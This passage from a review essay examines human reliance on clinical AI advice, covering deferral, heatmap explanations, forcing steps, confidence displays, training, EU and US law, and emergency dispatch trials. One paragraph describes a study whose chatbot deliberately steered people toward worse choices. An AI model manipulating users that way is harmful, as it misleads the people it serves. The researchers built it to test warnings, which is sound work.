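Deferral also changes which patients the clinician has to judge without help. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three common deferral methods on chest X-rays. In the training data, only 3.2% of images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred on about 10% of all images, they deferred on 38% to 48% of those with a collapsed lung. If the condition was equally rare among the test images, roughly 12 to 15% of the deferred images showed it, about four or five times the overall rate. With a system like this, a deferral is mild evidence that something is wrong, so a clinician would be mistaken to find it reassuring.

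The researchers then looked at how the mix of deferred cases affects people. They asked 226 online participants to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth, without feedback, and told all of them that the model had deferred to a human because that was safer or better. Some participants saw an even split of smooth and not smooth images, while others saw a set in which 90% were of one kind.

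People did worse on whichever kind of galaxy was more common. They classified 72% of smooth galaxies correctly when half the images were smooth, but 62% when nearly all were. Pesenti and colleagues think that participants expected a more even mix and so began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers. In the groups with an uneven mix, people who changed their answer after a long run were more likely to be wrong. This analysis was exploratory, and participants did not say what mix they had expected.

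The result differs from a better-known finding in airport security and cancer screening, where people who rarely see weapons or tumors tend to miss them. It is unclear which effect would be stronger at triage. Suppose 80% of the patients on whom a system defers can safely wait. Nurses who expect an even mix of urgent and non-urgent patients might escalate too many of them, while nurses who have grown used to harmless deferrals might miss the 20% who are urgent. Nurses who have worked with the system for months would presumably have a better idea of the mix than volunteers on a ten-minute task, provided they learn what happened to those patients.

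The galaxy experiment did not test whether deferral itself affected participants, because all of them read the same explanation and no group classified the same images without hearing about a model. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning users that deferred cases may be unevenly mixed, but they have not tried such a warning.

### Wordings that nobody has compared

Among these experiments, only Bondi and colleagues' compared ways of announcing a deferral, and it varied only whether people saw the notice and the prediction. The hospital clinicians read one message, as did the participants who made financial decisions, and the pilot of guided deferral used one format. Because the tasks and the people also differed, comparing results across the experiments cannot show which wording is best.

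Several plausible wordings for triage remain untested:

- **A reason for the deferral.** "The model is unsure" and "the model has seen few patients like this one" might lead a nurse to check different things. Wolczynski and colleagues list different reasons for withholding advice, and giving no reason at all, among the variations still to be studied.
- **A warning against false reassurance.** The hospital clinicians learned what a deferral meant once, before the cases began. The message itself could repeat it each time: "This does not mean low risk."
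- **The record of similar deferrals.** "One in five patients like this turned out to be urgent" would correct a nurse who expected none, or half.
- **A narrower choice.** "Level 2 or 3, clinician to decide" tells the nurse where the doubt lies, but might discourage a nurse who would otherwise have chosen level 1.

A comparison would have to count urgent patients, because they are the only ones a nurse can wrongly leave waiting. Detecting a difference as large as the one among the hospital clinicians, 31% missed versus 42%, would require about 300 urgent deferred cases for each wording, and somewhat more because each nurse would judge many patients. With written cases, 30 nurses could supply 300 by judging ten each. In live triage, if the system deferred on one patient in ten and a fifth of those were urgent, each wording would need about 15,000 patients, which would take a little over four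 months at a department the size of Fribourg's.

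## Training, interface design and legal duties meant to prevent over-reliance

Changing the wording of a deferral is one way a hospital can help staff notice when the AI is wrong. Researchers have also tried explaining the AI's answer, making people decide before they see it, showing the model's confidence, and teaching people where the AI fails. Most of these methods take time, and a triage assessment may last under two minutes, so even a few extra seconds per patient matter.

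### Explanations

A clinician who can see how a model reached its answer might be able to spot bad reasoning. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states and the same kind of case as the deferral experiment. Each clinician diagnosed two cases without AI and six with it. Three of the six came with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and the other three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over.

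Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and the table shows changes from that baseline.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy lost to the biased model. The 95% confidence interval for that improvement runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps could have had a moderate benefit or done slight harm. They did contain visible signs of the model's bias. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of patients over 80.

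Explanations also added little in an experiment that was not designed to mislead clinicians. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes how 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% accurate with both the prediction and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

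A triage model's explanation would probably be a list of findings instead of a heatmap. For the 71-year-old woman whose heart attack causes only nausea and exhaustion, the screen might read "level 3: heart rate 88, normal oxygen, no chest pain". These findings are all true, so to catch the error, the nurse has to realize that the patient's beta-blocker is holding her heart rate down, which the list doesn't mention. A nurse who could do that quickly might not need the explanation.

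### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick, intuitive response and makes a person think before accepting an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three of them in an experiment with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some had to decide before they saw the suggestion, some had to click a button to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

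| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice, and the three versions did not differ significantly. But overall accuracy hardly changed. If the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that when it was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time without a forcing step and about 67% with one. The steps seem to have made people somewhat more sceptical of good advice too.

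When the AI was wrong, participants who enjoy effortful thinking did significantly better with a forcing step, while the gain for other participants was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

Newer tests are less encouraging. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people talked to a chatbot that tried to steer them towards poor choices, such as a more expensive hotel with worse ratings. They followed its steering 71.7% of the time without a warning and 53.7% of the time with a well-timed one. When they also had to write a reply to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, not significantly better than with no warning. The study tested resistance to manipulation rather than the ability to catch honest errors, but its results do not support the idea that requiring more effort gives more protection.

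*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports the best test of having clinicians decide before they see the AI's assessment. Seventy American physicians each worked through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group wrote down its own assessment before seeing the AI's, and the other could consult the AI from the start. The physicians who decided first scored 82% and the others 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, those who had the AI from the start scored significantly higher, by 8.9 percentage points. Physicians who decided first took 688 seconds per case, and the others took 631.

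That result leaves open whether deciding first protects against bad advice, because the AI's advice was usually good. The AI scored 87% on its own, so physicians had more to gain by listening to it than by resisting it. Everett and colleagues also saw signs that the AI's supposedly independent opinion echoed what the physician had just typed. The Mount Sinai triage model has a similar problem, since the nurse's own triage level is one of its inputs. Having nurses decide first achieves less if the AI then repeats their answer.

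The time added at triage depends on the version. A 30-second wait for each of the 42,000 patients who visit the Fribourg department in a year would total 350 hours, though nurses could use the time to question patients. Recording the nurse's level before revealing the AI's should add much less time, because the nurse has to enter a level anyway.

### Clinicians who already reject good advice

All these steps make people rely on the AI less, which helps only if they were relying on it too much. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) found that clinicians relied on AI too little. The study combined six sets of simulated cases, covering knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and endoscopy, and involved more than 300 medical professionals and an AI that was usually about 80% accurate. The clinicians always gave their own diagnosis first.

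When the AI disagreed with them, participants changed their answer only 28% of the time. If they had been right and the AI was wrong, they switched to the wrong answer roughly once for every four to six times they kept the right one. If they had been wrong and the AI was right, they kept their mistake about twice as often as they corrected it. Berger and colleagues found much the same in their ten datasets. Only the seven spine specialists were more likely to correct a mistake than keep it.

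Cabitza and colleagues also report that reliance was appropriate in only 28% of cases, which they class as "poor". That figure is less bad than it sounds, because when the clinician and the AI are both right, their formula counts the case as a success only if the clinician's confidence goes up. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, a perfect nurse would follow the AI in all 120 cases where only the AI is right and hold firm in all 60 where only the nurse is right. If the AI's advice never changed this nurse's confidence, the score would be 18%, which falls in the lowest class, "insufficient".

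Cabitza and colleagues propose measuring over-use and under-use separately before a system goes live, then choosing training to match. Clinicians who stick to their own answers too often would practise on cases that show the AI's strengths, and those who defer too easily would practise on its errors. Nobody has yet tested whether this works, and Cabitza and colleagues list trials in live clinical settings as a next step. Every clinician in their studies had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, which may have caused some of the reluctance to change it.

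For a triage department, whether nurses rely on AI advice too much or too little matters more than the size of the problem. If they mostly reject correct advice to escalate, a forcing step meant to reduce reliance could increase the number of urgent patients left in the waiting room.

### Confidence, track records and wording

Showing the model's confidence takes almost no time, and in principle the nurse can use it to decide which recommendations to doubt. Even if the system already defers below 70% confidence, a nurse might want to know whether the model's confidence in a "level 3" recommendation is 72% or 97%.

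*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six designs on questions about meals for people with diabetes. The designs added text explanations, visual explanations, the AI's confidence, a prompt for participants to enter their own confidence, questions from the AI, or a chart of how well the participant and the AI had done so far. Each design had 18 participants, who answered 20 questions three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and again with the added feature.

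Before the extra help appeared, participants showed no ability to tell good advice from bad. They corrected 42% of their wrong answers when the AI was right and abandoned 46% of their right answers when the AI was wrong.

Showing the AI's confidence significantly increased accuracy (p = 0.004). The chart of past performance did not have a statistically significant effect (p = 0.092), and neither the AI's questions nor having participants enter their own confidence had a clear effect. The results for explanations are hard to interpret because the improvement is attributed to text explanations in the abstract but to visual ones in the results section. The ranking of the designs is tentative because each was tested with only 18 people and they were not compared directly. Participants always received the help last, on their third look at the question, so the extra look may account for part of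 the gain.

Physicians may benefit from a similar display. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating of each recommendation and a red, amber or green light. Three other language models from different families supplied the ratings. This second group scored significantly higher.

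This is one of the more promising results for triage, since a nurse can take in a coloured light in a second. But the trial tested the track record and the light together, so the separate benefit of each is unknown. The researchers also planted the errors, and other models may detect planted errors more easily than errors they tend to make themselves. If several models all underestimate the urgency of frequent visitors' cases, the light will be green even though the rating is too low.

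The wording of the advice can also matter. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, clinicians and lay people read eight summaries of calls to a crisis line and decided whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers varied the caller's race and religion at random. When a biased AI told participants what to do, they sent the police more often to Black and Muslim men. When it only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions were as unbiased as those made without AI. This supports using "raised risk of deterioration" rather than "assign level 2" in triage, although the flag leaves the nurse with more to work out.

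### Training on the AI's failures

The effect of general AI training is hard to evaluate because the Lahore trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, had no untrained comparison group.

A more specific approach, usually called onboarding, teaches people which cases a particular system gets wrong. Hussein Mozannar, David Sontag and colleagues tested a version of it in 2023. Their software searches past cases for groups in which people rely on the AI too much or too little and describes each group in a sentence. New users then practise on examples from each group and get feedback.

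Lay participants who looked for traffic lights in blurred road photographs became about 5% more accurate after this training, and no slower. The training made no clear difference when people answered multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help, possibly because the chatbot's explanations already gave them a way to judge its answers.

A triage lesson might teach nurses that the system ranks older women with nausea and exhaustion too low, then have them practise on cases like the 71-year-old's. This would spare each nurse the years it could take to discover such a weakness alone, but the department would have to find it first.

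Once it had done so, training each of Fribourg's 42 triage nurses for half an hour on 20 practice cases would take 21 hours in total, compared with 350 hours a year for the 30-second wait, and would not delay any patients. The department would need to repeat the training when the supplier updated the model. Nurses might also learn too broad a lesson and begin to overrule the system on every older woman.

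### Signals about when to trust the AI

A department could use a second program to recognise unreliable advice instead of training the nurse to do it. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, propose one based on a contextual bandit, an algorithm that learns by trial and error which choice works best in each situation.

1. The program receives the facts of the case, the person's opinion, the AI's opinion and the decision they are about to make.
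2. It estimates which answer would bring the highest reward, for instance one point for a correct diagnosis.
3. It marks each opinion as trustworthy if it matches that estimate, and untrustworthy if it doesn't.
4. When the outcome arrives, it updates its estimates.

One of the three algorithms they tried gives each possible answer, o, a score:

score(o) = θₒ·x + √(xᵀAₒ⁻¹x)

Here x is the list of facts and opinions from step 1. The first term is the reward the program predicts from past cases, and θₒ holds the weight it gives each item in the list. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large when the program has rarely chosen that answer in similar cases. Aₒ records those past choices.

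Suppose level 2 has an expected reward of 0.60 and a bonus of 0.05, while level 3 has an expected reward of 0.55 and a bonus of 0.15. The program picks level 3 because its total is 0.70, compared with 0.65 for level 2, even though level 2 has the higher expected reward. This helps the program learn and does no harm when the rewards are points in a simulation. At a triage desk, it would mean steering a patient towards a lower priority partly to gather information about the outcome.

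Henrique and Santos tested the idea by replaying decisions from three earlier experiments. In the medical one, 21 endoscopists had judged growths in 504 colonoscopy videos with an AI's help. With the published points converted to percentages, the endoscopists were right 80% of the time alone and 85% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. The best algorithm's own answers were right 96% of the time, another's 90%, and the third's 75%, which was worse than the endoscopists alone.

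The 96% probably overstates what a hospital could expect. The data contained 8,619 decisions about 504 growths, so each growth appeared about 17 times on average, and the program may have partly learned to recognise repeats. A different algorithm did best on each of the three datasets, so a hospital would not know in advance which to choose. The method also assumes that the program receives the correct answer immediately after each decision. Henrique and Santos acknowledge that outcomes may in practice come late or never, as they often do at triage.

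No clinician saw the signals, so the replay measured how good they were but not whether anybody would follow them. Mozannar and colleagues showed people case-by-case advice about when to rely on an AI. Without training, the advice made them slower and less accurate. Henrique and Santos cite a more successful experiment by Noti and Chen, in which a program showed the AI's advice only when it predicted that the advice would improve the person's decision. This method is close to deferral and takes the person's likely response into account.

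### What the law requires

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 classifies AI systems for triaging emergency patients and prioritising ambulance dispatch as high-risk. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, override them, and stay aware of automation bias. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

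These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses on this list, to December 2027 at the latest, so they may not bind hospitals until then.

The Act does not specify how well oversight has to work. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, point out that current legislation sets no specific criteria for adequate supervision. A supplier could therefore argue that a warning in the manual is enough, and a regulator would have no numerical limit to cite in response, such as a maximum rate at which clinicians accept wrong triage levels.

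Since 2016, American law has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so need not rely primarily on them. In 2022 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) named automation bias as a concern and argued that it is more likely when a clinician has little time. On that reasoning, software for time-critical decisions should be regulated as a device, because the clinician may have no chance to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA revised this guidance in January 2026, so the 2022 wording does not establish how it would treat a triage tool today.

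The American test is based on the assumption that clinicians will notice a bad recommendation if they can see the basis for it. The heatmap experiment is evidence against that assumption, even for clinicians who were not managing a queue of patients.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

European law requires that people overseeing AI systems be able to stay aware of automation bias. Vicente and Matute tested whether awareness is enough to prevent this bias in three experiments with students and online volunteers. Participants sorted images of invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. The AI classified most samples correctly but was always wrong about one type, which had a 60/40 split between dark and light cells. Partway through, participants had to continue without the AI.

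The table shows how often people misclassified the samples that the AI always got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

| Experiment | What participants read beforehand | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AI is wrong 20% of the time | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | The AI is right 80% of the time | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
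| 2 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | The same warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The warning helped in the second experiment. The third experiment repeated the second with new volunteers, and the warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning still protected people once the AI was off, because the warned group's later errors did not differ significantly from those of people who had never had AI. This evidence is weak, since the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other either.

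In the third experiment, more than 80% of the participants who used the AI noticed that it made errors, with or without a warning. On average they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. They still followed about a third of its errors, on a task that people without AI got almost entirely right. In the first experiment, the participants who had read nothing about accuracy estimated the error rate most accurately and followed the AI's errors most often.

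Suppliers might still do well to word error rates carefully, because it takes no extra work. Nurses may be more careful when told that a system is "wrong for one patient in five" than when told it is "80% accurate", although the difference between the two groups was not significant. Stating the error rate the first way did not make participants do worse on the samples the AI got right.

The warnings also had to remain effective for only about 14 minutes, whereas a triage nurse would read one during training and then work with the system for months. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, cautions that clinicians may become less vigilant over time if an AI rarely makes errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the decision, none of which a warning changes.

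## Randomised trials in live emergency care

Most experiments so far have used written cases or stored images, so a wrong answer harmed nobody. Three randomised trials have tested a model's advice on staff handling real emergencies: dispatchers in Denmark, dispatchers in Sweden and hospital doctors in the Netherlands. The advice barely changed what the Danish and Dutch staff did, but the Swedish staff usually followed it.

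### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

When someone's heart stops, the dispatcher has to recognise it from what the caller says, so that the caller can start chest compressions before the ambulance arrives. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a machine-learning model could help. The model analysed calls to Copenhagen's ambulance service, where about 70% of the dispatchers are nurses and the rest are paramedics. Every second, it recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far.

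If the probability passed a threshold, a computer randomly assigned the call to one of two groups. In one group, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen, and in the other, the system recorded the alert but did not show it. Dispatchers who saw an alert could ignore it or act on it by immediately sending an ambulance and a second vehicle with a doctor on board.

The researchers randomised 5,242 calls between September 2018 and December 2019. They then excluded 4,588, mostly false alerts for which the national cardiac arrest registry had no record of an arrest, leaving 654 confirmed arrests.

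| | Alert shown (318 arrests) | Alert hidden (336 arrests) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time from start of call to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Average time from alert to recognition | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Dispatcher began instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

The difference in recognition of cardiac arrest between the two groups could be due to chance (P = .15). Dispatchers who saw the alerts missed 22 arrests that they would have caught by following them. Dispatchers who did not see the alerts missed 9.5% of the arrests the model detected, and at that rate the first group would have missed about 30. The alerts may therefore have helped dispatchers recognise about 8 of those 30 arrests, or 27%. That is close to the 34% of cases in which people in Berger and colleagues' datasets switched to an AI's correct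 answer after disagreeing with it, but the Danish estimate is very uncertain.

The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Blomberg and colleagues chose its size to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, the gap between the model and unaided dispatchers in an earlier study. But the dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so alerts could have added at most 9.5 points, and only if dispatchers acted on every one. The published counts are consistent with a true effect anywhere from about 2 points worse to 7 points better.

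### Whether the dispatchers should have obeyed

Cardiac arrests are rare, even among emergency calls. Of the 169,049 calls the model processed, 1,110 concerned a confirmed arrest that no ambulance crew had witnessed. The model detected 85.0% of these, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. The model also gave false alerts on 2.6% of the other calls, which amounted to over 4,000 false alerts, compared with about 940 correct ones. Among the randomised calls on which dispatchers saw an alert, 82.2% of the alerts were false.

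An 18% chance of a cardiac arrest would easily justify sending a doctor, but the chance is much lower when the dispatcher has heard nothing in the call to suggest one. Across both groups, dispatchers sent the full cardiac-arrest response to 2,764 of the 4,283 calls with false alerts. Following every alert would have sent it to the other 1,519 as well and caught 54 more arrests. The model was therefore right in only about 1 in 29 of the cases where following it would have changed the response.

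The dispatchers were right to overrule the system if all errors count equally, but wrong if a missed arrest does more than 28 times as much harm as an unnecessary full response. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that always following the system would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%. Many services would probably accept that in return for recognising 54 more arrests in 16 months. But each full response ties up a doctor, and a caller might start chest compressions on somebody whose heart is beating.

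I am therefore reluctant to call the dispatchers careless, though by most ways of weighing the harm they relied on the alerts too little. The protocol also gave them only two options. An alert that prompted them to ask again about the patient's breathing would have taken a few seconds and would not have required sending an ambulance, and they might have been more willing to act on it.

Blomberg and colleagues say they should have trained the dispatchers more, and they recommend reducing false alerts. The dispatchers would have learned little about the model's value from experience alone. They saw 2,581 alerts, of which about 30 concerned a confirmed arrest that they would otherwise have missed. That is one useful alert in 85, or one every 16 days for the whole dispatch centre. A dispatcher could work for months without seeing a useful alert, while regularly seeing false ones.

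### Why the trial could not show over-reliance

The main analysis reasonably excluded false alerts, since a dispatcher can only recognise a real arrest. But the 4,283 excluded calls would include every commission error, which in this setting means sending the full response, or starting chest compressions, because of a false alert.

The trial had the data to test whether false alerts led to more full responses. Dispatchers were randomly shown 2,122 of the false alerts and not the other 2,161, so a higher rate of full responses in the first group would have been caused by the alerts. With groups of that size, the comparison would probably have detected a difference of about four percentage points. The published figure of 2,764 full responses combines the two groups, so it is impossible to tell whether the alerts had this effect.

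The trial also could not measure omission errors. The computer randomised a call only after the model had raised an alert, so the 15% of arrests that the model missed never entered the trial. Dispatchers had little reason to be reassured by the absence of an alert anyway, because overloaded servers left about a quarter of calls unprocessed and the trial hid half of the alerts. Only about a third of all arrests would have produced an alert on the screen. In a service that showed every alert, the absence of one would be stronger evidence against an arrest, and staff might start to rely on it.

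### Choosing who gets the next ambulance

In the Swedish trial, known as MADLAD, the model compared patients with each other. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied two dispatch centres that serve about half a million people. At these centres, two or more patients are sometimes waiting when only one ambulance is free. All the patients were adults whom a nurse had already judged to need an ambulance but not lights and sirens.

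1. The dispatcher selected the waiting patients on the screen and pressed a button to compare them.
2. The server calculated a risk score for each patient, from the nurse's structured answers and free-text notes, and randomly decided whether to show the result.
3. If it did, a mark appeared beside the patient with the highest score. The mark was red if the model's confidence was high and orange if it was low.
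4. The dispatcher conferred with the nurses who had taken the calls, then sent the ambulance to whichever patient they thought needed it most.

When the ambulance crews arrived, they measured each patient's vital signs, which the researchers combined into NEWS 2, a standard severity score. A choice counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest score, or if the scores were tied.

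| | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 55.7% |
| Staff without the model's advice (585 situations) | 62.5% |
| Staff with the model's advice (660 situations) | 68.3% |
| Always following the model (calculated afterwards) | 72.2% |

The improvement from 62.5% to 68.3% was only just statistically significant (odds ratio 1.28, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63, p = 0.047). The researchers filled in missing vital signs with a method that involves random numbers, and they acknowledge that different random numbers could have made the result non-significant. They stopped at 1,245 situations instead of the planned 1,500 because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. A second measure, based on what the ambulance crew and hospital later did for the patient, improved by a similar amount.

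Staff sent the ambulance to the patient with the highest risk score in 80.9% of situations when they could see the mark, and in 54.0% when they could not. They usually had only two patients to choose from, so 54.0% is not far above chance. Staff judgements of who was most ill evidently differed considerably from the model's ranking, and a second opinion is most useful when there is such a difference.

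These figures also allow a rough test of whether staff followed the model in the right cases. Staff disagreed with the model in 46.0% of situations without the mark and 19.1% with it, so the mark led them to follow the model in about 58% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. Always following the model would have added 9.7 points to their accuracy. Following it in a random 58% of disagreements would have added 58% of that, or 5.7 points, which is close to the actual gain of 5.8 points.

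On average, the Swedish staff did about as well as Nurse C in the earlier example, who switched at random. They gained because the model was better than they were overall, and there is no sign that they could tell its good advice from its bad. They may have had some ability to do so, since the margin of error on the gain is about five points either way. The vital signs the crew found are also an imperfect guide to who needed the ambulance most.

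### A confidence marker that made no difference

The colour of the mark, red or orange, indicated how likely the model was to be right. The patient whom the model ranked highest had the highest severity score in 78.5% of situations with a red mark and 67.4% of those with an orange one. Staff followed the red marks 81.7% of the time and the orange ones 80.3%, which is not a meaningful difference.

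Li and Steyvers's volunteers learned to use an AI's confidence within minutes, but they found out the correct answer after every case. The Swedish staff saw the marks in only 660 situations over almost four years, or about 14 a month across the whole group, and the trial procedure didn't include telling them how the patients turned out. It would therefore have been surprising if they had learned how far to trust the colours.

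The orange situations are roughly those in which a deferring system would give no recommendation. Spangler and colleagues calculated that using the model's choice in every red situation and the staff's actual choice in every orange one would have given an accuracy of 71.8%, almost the same as always following the model. But the staff had seen the model's recommendation in the orange situations and usually followed it. If the system had deferred, they would not have seen it, and their choices would probably have been closer to those of the unaided group.

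MADLAD is also the only one of these trials to measure compliance over time. The odds that staff followed the model changed by a factor of 0.98 a month (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.001), and the researchers found no evidence of a trend. But a 2% monthly fall in the odds would take compliance from about 87% to 73% over 46 months, and the data are compatible with both that decline and no change. Unaided choices did not improve over the period, so staff do not seem to have learned from the model how to identify the sickest patient.

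Two details suggest that the Swedish dispatchers wanted the advice. More situations ended up in the group that saw it (969 against 876 before exclusions), and the researchers suspect that some dispatchers repeated the comparison when the server withheld the result. When dispatchers saw the advice, they also sent the ambulance sooner after pressing the button (a median of 96 seconds, compared with 202). They may have saved time on a difficult discussion, or they may have checked less. The trial did not record their discussions, and the researchers had not planned to analyse the timing.

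### A score that changed one plan in 644

The Dutch trial, MARS-ED, tested a score called the RISKINDEX in the emergency department of Maastricht's university hospital. The score estimates a patient's risk of dying within 31 days from age, sex and at least four routine laboratory results. *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol* (van Dam, van Doorn and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The doctor first assessed the patient fully and answered questions about how ill the patient seemed. For a random half of the patients, a researcher then showed the doctor the score and asked whether it was higher or lower than expected, and whether the doctor wanted to change the treatment plan.

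ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports that 6.9% of the trial's 1,303 patients died within 31 days. The score had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for the doctors' own judgements, depending on the question. Yet doctors changed the plan for only 1 of the 644 patients whose score they saw. Hospital admissions, intensive-care admissions and length of stay were similar in both groups, and 45 patients died in each.

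The score was higher than the doctors expected for 26.6% of patients and lower for 24.6%. These differences affected about 330 patients, but only one patient's plan changed. The questionnaire also counted small changes, such as another test or a second look at the patient during the visit, but doctors could have watched a patient more closely without calling it a change of plan.

Doctors who disregarded the score this completely could not have been misled by it, so the trial gives no sign of automation bias. It is weaker evidence of under-reliance, because the researchers would need to know which of the 643 unchanged plans should have been different. The equal number of deaths does not show whether the doctors relied on the score too little, because the two groups received much the same treatment.

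There are also good reasons why a score like this might change nothing. A higher risk of death does not indicate what a doctor should do. The hospital admitted 62.5% of the patients, and for many of them the doctor may already have ordered everything that could help. The doctors also saw the score after making a plan, so it could have an effect only if they reversed a decision. The clinicians in Cabitza and colleagues' study also answered first, and they changed their diagnosis in 28% of disagreements. However, they saw a rival diagnosis, whereas the Dutch doctors saw only a risk score.

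The trial resembles triage less than the two dispatch trials do. A general practitioner, a specialist or an ambulance crew had assessed nearly all the patients before they arrived, and the doctors had laboratory results that a triage nurse would not have.

### An 18,000-patient comparison in Istanbul

A much larger study reports far greater benefits than these trials. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) compared three ways of triaging adults at a public hospital in Istanbul over 23 days in late 2024. Nurses triaged 6,000 patients with Infermedica, a commercial AI tool that recommends an urgency category from a patient's age, sex, symptoms and history. They used the ESI for another 6,000 and the Manchester Triage System, a five-level scale common in Europe, for the rest.

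| | Infermedica | ESI | Manchester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait to see a doctor | 15 minutes | 25 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Complications | 4.4% | 7.2% | 10.3% |
| Patients in the "poor" risk group | 9.9% | 10.2% | 20.0% |
| Odds ratio for death, Infermedica compared with this scale | – | 0.61 | 0.39 |

An odds ratio of 0.39 means that the odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester scale. The study's design does not support attributing this difference to triage, though a real effect of that size would be among the most important findings in emergency medicine.

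It is unclear whether this was a randomised trial. The abstract describes random assignment, but the discussion describes an observational design that rules out firm conclusions about causes. A computer selected the 18,000 patients from the hospital's records, then divided them among the three systems. An ethics committee approved the study in June 2025, seven months after the last patient's visit, as an analysis of routine data with no intervention beyond standard care. But the study may have gone beyond standard care, because the hospital's standard triage uses three colours and the nurses had three days of training in the systems under test.

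The groups were not equally ill. The "poor" risk group consisted of patients with severely abnormal vital signs, life-threatening symptoms or a need for immediate treatment, and Boğa applied the same definition to all three systems. Random assignment of 18,000 people would have spread these patients evenly, but the Manchester group had twice as many as the Infermedica group. That difference alone would lead to more deaths and complications in the Manchester group. The study also excluded everyone who had unstable vital signs or needed immediate lifesaving treatment, so it should have had hardly any "poor" risk patients.

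The implied number of deaths is hard to believe. The odds ratio of 0.39 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.32 to 0.47. By the standard formula, an interval that narrow requires roughly 150 deaths in the Infermedica group and 375 in the Manchester group, which is about 6% of the Manchester patients. In Maastricht, 6.9% of patients died within 31 days, and their median age was 69. It is very unlikely that almost as large a share of the Istanbul patients died before leaving the emergency department, especially since the study had excluded the most unstable.

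Other figures are inconsistent. Two doctors reviewed 300 charts from each group for triage errors, but the error table lists 6,000 patients per group and 57 errors for Infermedica. The definition of "recovered" includes patients who died in the department, which is presumably a drafting mistake. The mortality result should not be used as evidence until someone has checked the underlying records.

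Even a sound version of this study would provide little evidence about reliance, because it compares three complete systems and treats the nurse as part of each one. Boğa recommends that hospitals let clinicians override the AI, but does not report how often the nurses disagreed with Infermedica, how often they overrode it, or whether they were right when they did.

### Why compliance differed so much

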